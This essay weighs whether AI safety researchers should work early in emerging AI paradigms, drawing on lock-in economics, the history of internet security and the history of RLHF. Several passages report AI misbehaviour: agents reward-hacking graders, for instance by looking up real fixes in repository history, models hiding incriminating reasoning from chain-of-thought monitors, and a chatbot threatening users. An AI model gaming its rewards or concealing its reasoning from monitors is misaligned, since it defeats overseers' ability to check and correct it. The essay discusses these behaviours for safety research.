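# Should AI safety researchers move early into emerging AI paradigms?

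## What does it mean for safety research to enter an AI paradigm early?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. Most safety researchers work on the kind of system that leading companies currently sell, but every few years those companies change how they build it. Each new method brings new practices for choosing data, scoring a system's work, and deciding what to test before release, and later developers tend to copy them. Entering a paradigm early means doing safety work within a new method before its practices have spread, in the hope that later developers will copy safer ones. Because nobody knows which new method will be widely adopted, researchers could instead study in more depth the systems people already depend on.

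### How developers build a current model

Nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Each layer transforms the data it receives and passes the result to the next. When the final output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly.

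The work begins with pre-training, in which developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model, for example, practises predicting the next piece of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine the base model, either by training it on worked examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score, or reward. The score can come from people's preferences among answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as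 whether a program runs. A large language model (LLM) is a model pre-trained mostly on text and then refined by fine-tuning and RL.

The network inside an LLM is usually a transformer, a design from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an operation called attention lets the model use the most relevant earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers before the model produces the next token, which limits how many steps of reasoning the model can perform in a row without writing anything down. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower layers only as written tokens, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK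 AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes this argument.

That text is the chain of thought (CoT), which a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. Raschka, who writes about LLM architectures, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model first writes down 5 and 5, works out that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. An overseer can read those lines, and so can a second program that looks for signs of cheating or sabotage. Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, here mainly by reading the chain of thought. It is never complete because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a model can do some of its reasoning in its internal activations and write down only the harmless part.

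An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software that lets it act, take in the result and act again. To train an agent by RL, a developer needs a training environment for it to practise in, made up of tasks, tools and a grader that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the environment business and at AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, describe environments that are working copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal. In the Airbnb copy, the agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. Reward hacking is when the agent earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task.

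World models come from a partly separate line of work. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, and its developers often use the predictions to plan actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) traces the line back to systems such as that of Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018, which learned a compact imitation of an environment and then trained an agent inside it. The term has since broadened, and *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives two definitions. For Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, a world model lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. For Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the start-up World Labs, it learns the structure of space and time, including how light falls on a surface. A safety researcher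 would look for different failures in each, because a wrong prediction does more damage when an agent is about to act on it than when a viewer is looking at a scene.

### Where defaults sit in one coding agent

A paradigm is the dominant combination of architecture, training method and data used to build frontier AI at a given time. A default is a design choice or convention that developers adopt unless they have a reason not to. A paradigm contains many defaults, few of which look like safety decisions. An agent that fixes software bugs illustrates where these defaults occur.

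An agent's developer starts by choosing an architecture. The default is a transformer that sends each token through its layers once. A looped transformer instead runs some layers several times per token, which gets more computation out of the same weights. The choice affects how much reasoning the agent can do without writing it down, though an engineer might make it on cost alone.

The training data comes next, and it includes code and prose from the internet as well as output from earlier models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, published in May 2026, describes how companies keep an older model's successful answers and reasoning and mix them into the training of its successor. This can pass on old behaviour without anyone choosing it. In experiments that Forethought cites, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every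 case in which the teacher carried them out.

Next the agent practises. In a typical task, as Barber and Denain describe it, the environment holds a software repository frozen at one point in its history, with a set of failing tests. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs the tests and gives a reward if they pass. The people who build the task set several defaults. If they leave the repository's later history in place, the agent can look up the real fix, which one interviewee named as a way models cheat. If the grader checks only the tests, it gives the same reward for a careful repair and an ugly one. Outside suppliers make many of these choices and sell the tasks for roughly $200 to $2,000 each, so a researcher who wants to change the defaults may have to talk to a start-up rather than the model's developer.

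Mistakes made at this early stage can be hard to see later. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training while their scores on ordinary performance measures held steady or rose. The paper also found that the exploits could spread from a capable teacher model to student models.

The developer also decides whether to score the chain of thought or only the result, whether to penalise length, and who gets to read the reasoning. No setting is obviously safe. Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the reasoning text may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision, and that heavy training on results alone may let the text drift away from legible English.

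Safety tests come at the end of a model's development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, describes a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended at all on reading that reasoning, part of the fall could come from less revealing text rather than better behaviour. A researcher who joins only at the testing stage can measure a problem like this but has little power over its causes, which lie in the architecture, the data and the grading.

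### One researcher-year

Suppose a funder can pay for one researcher for one year. The researcher could work on systems already in use, where the need is plain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and standardised safety practices, with incidents on the rise. The results would help current users immediately, and some of their value would outlast the present paradigm. A result's transfer is the share of its value that survives a change of paradigm.

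A researcher could instead spend the year on a method that may become dominant. Its conventions are still open, so a modest contribution could shape what many developers do later. Forethought describes "wet cement" moments, when nobody has yet settled how models should behave in a new role and a first standard can matter a great deal. That standard can then become locked in, because for each developer the drawbacks of switching outweigh the benefits. But the method may never be widely adopted, in which case most of the year is wasted. Early standards can also be bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon and leave society vulnerable if they wait for proof.

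The two options overlap. Training environments belong to the current LLM paradigm, but the market for them is young enough that Barber and Denain expected it to look quite different within a year. Entry is early when the defaults are not yet settled, and that can be true of one part of a mature technology.

Researchers can enter a paradigm early in several ways. One is to build tools that developers of the new method would want anyway, with safer choices built in. Examples include a grader that resists known exploits, or a guardrail that uses a world model to predict an action's consequences and blocks the action if they look dangerous. Building a tool early doesn't guarantee that it will work. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found that the predictions could be unreliable, and that even reliable ones sometimes failed to change what the agent did. Another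 risk is that a well-made training environment improves general ability as readily as good conduct, so the researcher mainly speeds up the developer's progress.

Publishing a test takes less effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes a prompt for having a capable language model score another model's reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any developer can use the prompt, but doing so is voluntary.

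A researcher who joins a developer gives up some independence to be present when decisions are made. Only insiders can act on some requests. Korbak and colleagues, for example, asked developers to weigh monitorability when deciding whether to go ahead with a new architecture, and to record the decision in the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Outsiders can read the card only after the training run is over.

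Funders can also support a standard that several companies would follow. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, mentions one organisation working on this, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler. In the same article, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urges OpenAI's chief scientist to lead an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. He thought political will would not be enough without careful technical specifications. Somebody has to write those specifications before companies can sign on to a standard.

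### How new is a new paradigm?

Whether an AI method counts as new is a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, lists the landmarks that led to present LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. The essay uses these dates to forecast when the next landmark might arrive. It also treats the list as an evolutionary tree, in which any two AI systems have a last common ancestor. The useful question about a future system is how far back its common ancestor with LLMs lies.

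Looped transformers branch off from LLMs very late. They keep the transformer, the pre-training and the RL, and they can still write a chain of thought. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a world model in September that is further from LLMs. It is a transformer pre-trained from scratch, but on images, video and 3D as well as text, and it outputs scenes. LeCun expects human-level AI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which would put the split somewhere after 2010. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else, so on his view the new paradigm would share less of its ancestry with LLMs.

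Researchers disagree about how large a step must be to count as a new paradigm. Korbak and colleagues call the move from RLHF to reasoning models a change of paradigm, although it is only the latest entry on the essay's list. Raschka sees no fundamental shift in the recent push to train models on whole computer desktops. A change's position in the tree is also a poor guide to how much it matters for safety. Looping is a small step in ancestry, but it bears directly on the written reasoning that monitors depend on, whereas researchers might still be able to run the same behavioural tests on a system with a more distant ancestor.

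In December 2026, LLM agents are the dominant paradigm by a wide margin. Some LLMs now use looping, which means running the same layers more than once for each token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with downloadable weights, runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro also openly loops. GPT-6 Astra is only reported to loop, by the technology publication The Information, and Raschka thinks the report is probably right. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) proposed a new variant of the design in late November. Other researchers have started separate programmes on world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that LeCun regards LLMs as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI. Others are giving LLM agents a world model to consult before they act.

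## Why do technical defaults become hard to change?

The case for entering an AI paradigm early depends on its defaults becoming hard to change later. If developers could easily replace a grading convention or an architecture at any time, safety researchers could wait until they knew which choices were dangerous. Economists have studied the same problem in typewriters, railways and video recorders since the 1980s. Their best-known model shows how a default becomes fixed and how long an outsider has to influence it.

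### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. In his earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half start out preferring A and half B. A technology's payoff is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each earlier adopter of that technology. The increase can come from experience, as when aircraft designs improve once they are flying, or from compatibility. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more connecting lines use it. In AI, A and B might be two formats for training environments, and the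 adopters might be the start-ups that build them.

Suppose that new adopters who prefer B would get 20 units of value from B and 10.5 from A if nobody had adopted either, and that each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 unit to its value. If A leads by 9 adopters, it is worth 19.5 to them, counting only its extra adopters, so they still choose B. If A leads by 10, it is worth 20.5, and they choose A. Their choice changes when A's lead exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the value each earlier adopter adds, which here is 9.5 divided by 1. A is then locked in, because every new adopter chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

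Until that point the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Let N be the lead that produces lock-in on either side, and let d be A's present lead, which is negative if A is behind. A's chance of winning from d is the average of its chances from d − 1 and d + 1. The chance therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at −N to 1 at N, which gives (N + d)/2N. Similar reasoning, with one added for the next arrival, gives the expected number of further adopters before lock-in as N² − d². With N = 10, the results are:

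| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Expected further adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 4 | 70% | 84 |
| 8 | 90% | 36 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

If a safety group persuades two extra developers to adopt A, A's lead rises by 2 and its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points, whether A was level, 8 ahead or 8 behind. From a lead of 9, the gain is only 5 points because one more adopter is enough to win. Soon after lock-in, the same effort achieves nothing, because the winner doesn't need the help and two adopters can't rescue the loser once the lead reaches 12, which takes only two more arrivals.

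In this model, an early adopter has no more influence than a later one while the contest is open, but a researcher who comes early is more likely to find it open. The contest can end much sooner than the averages in the table suggest. From a lead of 8, it lasts for another 36 adopters on average, but there is a one-in-four chance that the next two both prefer A and end it. From a level start, it lasts for 100 adopters on average, but the chance that it is still open is about 68% after 50 adopters and about 37% after 100.

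The better technology doesn't always win. If B's supporters give up when they are 5 behind, while A's hold out until they are 15 behind, A wins three times out of four from an even start, even if B would have served everyone better in the long run. Arthur concluded that a government that clearly prefers one technology should support it from the start. Once a market has locked in to one technology, a small subsidy to the loser has no effect, and a large one may drive out the winner.

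These results depend on payoffs that keep rising with adoption. If popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites, adopters move to whichever option is less popular and the market splits. If the gains from experience run out, both technologies may survive. Arthur also assumed that adopters can't wait, that nobody owns or subsidises either technology, and that only past adoption affects the payoff. He thought expectations could make lock-in worse, since people may choose a technology because they expect others to.

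### Waiting for evidence

Early researchers also know less. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) summarizes it: there is always a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its path. In Collingridge's example, engineers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause. By the time people could see the need for a change, making one had become slow and expensive.

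Both halves of the dilemma come from adoption, which reveals a technology's effects but also locks the technology in. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that these effects become evident only as people build the technology, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life.

Arthur's model can put rough numbers on the choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose a researcher can recruit two adopters, either now or after 50 others have chosen, and that by then everyone will know which default is safer. Recruiting now raises the safer default's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the researcher has picked the right one, and lowers it by 10 if not. Waiting ensures the right pick, but the chance that the contest is still open is only 68%, so the expected gain is about 6.8 points. The researcher would have to be about 84% sure of their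 pick to do better by acting now. If the evidence took 100 adopters to arrive, they would need to be only 68% sure.

The numbers will differ in real cases, but the example shows that the fact that a default will soon be hard to change doesn't by itself justify acting early. Researchers also need to be fairly confident about which default is safer, and for some AI defaults, such as whether to score the chain of thought, the answer isn't obvious. They can get evidence without waiting for the field to adopt a default, for instance by training small models under both options and comparing them, but this works only for harms that show up at a small scale.

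### The keyboard dispute

Arthur's model shows that a market can settle on the worse technology, but not how often this happens. Economists have argued about how often mainly using the example of the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arranged the keys by trial and error to stop his machine's typebars from clashing. Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars didn't need the layout. Yet the main makers of those machines began to offer it between 1895 and 1905.

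David's explanation starts with touch typing, which its inventors adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. A typewriter is useful only with a typist who knows its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Typists also found it hard to relearn their skill on another layout, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

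David thought the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard layout patented by August Dvorak and a colleague paid for itself within ten days. But he added that one case couldn't show how common such outcomes are.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the argument for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Dvorak had a financial stake in his layout and was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert. By one expert's account, he ran the Navy experiment himself. The Navy report measured the Dvorak group's progress from its first test to its last, but measured the QWERTY group's progress from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Using a four-test average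 as the starting point was alone enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half.

A more careful study for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, found the opposite. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had extra training on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typing contests in 1888 and 1889 in which other keyboards did well, so QWERTY had faced real competition. The ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak ahead by 2.3% to 6.2%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, wrote that David's article had helped to entrench misconceptions, including the idea that QWERTY was less efficient.

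The critics have the better evidence on the keyboard itself. QWERTY isn't much worse than the alternative, but it is still a case of lock-in, because 100 hours of retraining is a lot for a few per cent of extra speed.

In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that economists had confused. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not a mistake. Only the third is a market error that someone could have corrected. In that case, people know, or could find out, that a better option is achievable, but they don't take it.

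They expected such errors to be rare, because anyone who spots one can profit from it. The owner of the better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. In their example with 100 eventual adopters, the owner of the better technology could afford to spend up to 2,090 on inducements, and the owner of the worse one only 1,450. They also pointed to Sony's Betamax video recorders, which had almost the whole US market for nearly two years. VHS machines could record for longer and overtook Betamax within months of their US launch in 1977.

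This argument is less reassuring about safety than about recording time. Buyers of video recorders wanted longer tapes and would pay for them, but much of the benefit of a safer AI default goes to people other than the developer and its customers. The developer can't charge those people, so it has less to spend on winning early adopters. An unsafe default could therefore persist even when everyone knows about the safer one.

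### Retrofitting security to the internet

Engineers have tried several times to replace an unsafe default on the internet after almost everyone had adopted it. The internet's early protocols mostly accepted messages without verifying them. A network could announce that it was the route to someone else's addresses. An attacker could send a false answer when a computer looked up a domain name, and anyone between a user and a website could read or alter the page. Engineers eventually designed a fix for each weakness, but the fixes spread at very different speeds.

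The fix for domain names is DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to their records. Its core standards date from 2005, and operators signed the root, the top of the naming system, in 2010, but in the mid-2020s only about one in twenty .com domains had signatures. Adoption has been somewhat better in routing, where signed records of which network may announce which addresses covered about half of all routes by 2024, more than a decade after networks began publishing them. These records authenticate only the origin of a route. BGPsec, a protocol that would authenticate the whole path, became a standard in 2017, but hardly anyone uses it.

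Encrypted web traffic, or HTTPS, spread much further. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rose from 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off.

The difference lies partly in who benefits. A website that switched to HTTPS protected its own visitors at once, because their browsers already supported it. A domain owner who adds signatures protects only users whose internet provider or other name service checks those signatures, and a mistake in signing can make the domain unreachable. A network that publishes routing records depends on other networks to reject false announcements. Early adopters of these two fixes take on the burden but get little benefit until others act too. In Arthur's terms, the benefit rises with adoption, and the insecure default started with an enormous lead.

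The price and difficulty of getting a certificate, which a site needs for HTTPS, also mattered. Certificates are now free and easy to get for public websites. They are still complicated to get for private addresses, such as a home router's, because many networks reuse the same address and no single owner can prove a right to it. The remaining insecure traffic is concentrated at these private addresses. Thompson and colleagues report that on Linux, HTTPS made up 84% of visits overall but nearly 97% of visits to public sites.

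Google also used Chrome to pressure sites that hadn't switched. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), the browser began labeling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018, trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021, and offering an optional warning in 2022. Only the label came early enough to contribute to the climb. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues) announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before making an insecure connection.

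Google could do this because few insecure sites remained. In a trial of the setting, the median user saw less than one warning a week. In 2015, the same warning would have interrupted people constantly. Netscape had introduced HTTPS in 1994, so even this successful retrofit took about 25 years.

### Does AI fit the model?

Hardware is the best-documented source of lock-in in AI. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplications that neural networks require. Deep networks succeeded only after researchers began running them on graphics processing units (GPUs),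 chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify images of cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The transformer benefited from the same chips. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a design that trains efficiently on existing hardware attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable. Graph neural networks, which pass information only between linked items, suit current hardware less well and are orders of magnitude slower to train on it, according to *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025). *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time.

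None of this proves that the neglected designs are better. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

Chips also change slowly. When Hooker wrote, a new one took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it was worth making only if it would stay in use for more than three years. Chip designers therefore designed for methods that companies were already selling. A 2026 survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, still lists inflexibility and ecosystem lock-in as drawbacks of chips built specifically for AI, such as Google's TPUs.

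Software and know-how also make defaults hard to change. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn Lisp or Prolog, which were made for logic and were awkward for writing neural networks. Today's engineers have years of experience keeping large transformers stable during training, and a rival design would start without that experience.

These forces hold some defaults much more firmly than others. A looped transformer repeats the same matrix multiplications as an ordinary one, so existing chips can run it. The rules for grading an agent or scoring its chain of thought are in software, so a developer can change them between training runs. Hardware therefore favours the transformer but does not ensure that its reasoning stays readable.

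AI also departs from Arthur's assumptions in ways that weaken lock-in. His model has many small adopters who each choose once, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each can choose again with every new model. If five developers were the only adopters, neither technology could build up a lead of 10. A large developer can also test an alternative on a small model first, and can pay for the switch itself if the gain looks big enough.

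The history of the field partly supports this. Since 2017, training methods have changed quickly, while the architecture and hardware beneath them have changed much less. Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback and then training for long written reasoning within a few years of each other, and earlier conventions did little to stop them. But both methods were additions to the transformer and ran on the same kinds of chip.

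When lock-in is weak, a few developers can adopt a safer default quickly, much as Google changed the behaviour of a browser used by billions, but they can abandon it just as quickly when a competitor gains an edge without it. Safety researchers who move early therefore need a default that is still undecided but will be hard to reverse later. The suppliers of training environments may come closest to meeting Arthur's conditions for lock-in, because there are many of them, they sell to several developers, and a shared format would become more useful to each supplier as others adopted it.

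## What happened when safety researchers arrived early in the past?

Safety researchers have tried before to set defaults in AI early. In 2017, some of them developed a way to train models on human judgments, which became standard practice. Around the same time, they published test environments for learning agents, but these did not become a normal part of frontier training. In 2024, a government institute released a toolkit for testing models that many other evaluators now use. Outside AI, ethicists and social scientists have joined laboratories to see whether they could influence research as it happened.

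These cases can't show how often early entry succeeds, because people remember the attempts that worked, and proposals that nobody adopted leave little record. They also lack a control group, since we can't observe what would have happened in 2017 without the safety researchers. The best guide is what other people were already doing, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

### Learning from human preferences

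Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. A programmer would have to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot might satisfy that definition while leaving the table dirty. But a person can usually tell which of two attempts went better.

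Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into a reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model. These steps happen at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour and the reward model keeps learning from their choices.

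If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, its predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts who will win. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

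Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that could see the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than with the game's own score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

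The low cost was the main advance. Other researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

They also found that the method could fail when the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. In that test, a program generated the comparisons from the game's real score, and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), combined comparisons with human demonstrations and did better than pure imitation in seven of nine games. It also reported reward hacking, in which agents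 exploited flaws in the learned reward.

Moving the method to language took longer than planned. Christiano later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had hoped to have a language version in the first half of 2018. OpenAI finished its first language project in 2019. It built InstructGPT, the version that reached customers, from its GPT-3 model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

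About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. They first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons at once. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model made it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

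The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

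The results on harm were weaker. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic. It also didn't improve on measures of social bias. This was partly because OpenAI had asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training.

Ouyang and colleagues thought that developers might not adopt a safety method with a high "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance elsewhere. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, but mixing in some of the original pre-training data recovered most of the loss. A developer who adopted RLHF therefore got a more popular product with only a modest loss of performance, and didn't have to wait for competitors to adopt it too, just as a website could benefit from HTTPS before other sites used it.

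Developers still use RLHF to refine their models. Automatic checks now supply much of the reward for tasks such as coding, but preferences from people, or from AI models that stand in for them, remain useful for tasks without a clear right answer.

### Safer models or an earlier product?

RLHF is the clearest case of safety researchers creating a default training method. People disagree about whether this was good for safety, because training models to follow instructions also made them easier to sell. The argument became heated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

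Christiano defended the work on RLHF in a 2023 essay. He saw RLHF as a basic step towards harder methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge work they couldn't judge alone. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. He also thought researchers would learn more from building the method and watching it fail than from predicting its failures. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

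Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought the chat interface and free access mattered more. He argued that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

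Their estimates were closer than they first seemed. Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano could accept that figure. He thought ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole.

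The InstructGPT experiments offer some evidence of how much RLHF contributed. Contractors preferred the imitation-trained model to GPT-3 with a good prompt, and preferred the models with reinforcement learning to both, so part of the improvement didn't require RLHF. But the experiments mostly used ordinary requests, and a public chatbot also has to handle people who try to make it misbehave. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. He argued that if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its behaviour showed that the next best method couldn't produce a viable product. But he was an outsider guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought poor training data was a more likely explanation, because Sydney repeated itself more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF.

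Another objection was that safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF first, because companies would have developed it anyway, or are to blame for the commercial boost, because companies wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way can matter a great deal. He thought it was useful to steer developers towards a clean method with an adjustable reward and away from a collection of ad hoc fixes.

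That answer is reasonable, but an earlier start also brings forward the commercial effects. Its value for safety depends on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work he had in mind didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods like debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those methods actually needed. He said the best argument against the work's impact was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

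Safety researchers probably affected when developers adopted RLHF more than whether they adopted it. Academics had already published the basic idea, and its commercial value would have been obvious once language models could hold a conversation. Habryka's best evidence to the contrary was that, by his count, no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. In the 2022 measurements, RLHF improved usefulness much more than harmlessness.

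### Test environments that frontier developers didn't need

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 preferences paper, was also the lead author of DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The paper introduced a set of small environments, each laid out like a chess board, for testing whether learning agents behave safely. Its goal was to make a young field's arguments more concrete and give researchers a way to measure progress.

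Every environment had an ordinary reward that the agent could see and a hidden score, visible only to the researchers, that measured whether the agent had done what they wanted. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes one environment in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box straight ahead traps it permanently in a corner and earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35. A slightly longer route moves the box sideways, so that it can still be moved again, and earns 43 on both. An agent that maximizes only the visible reward will take the shorter route and trap the box.

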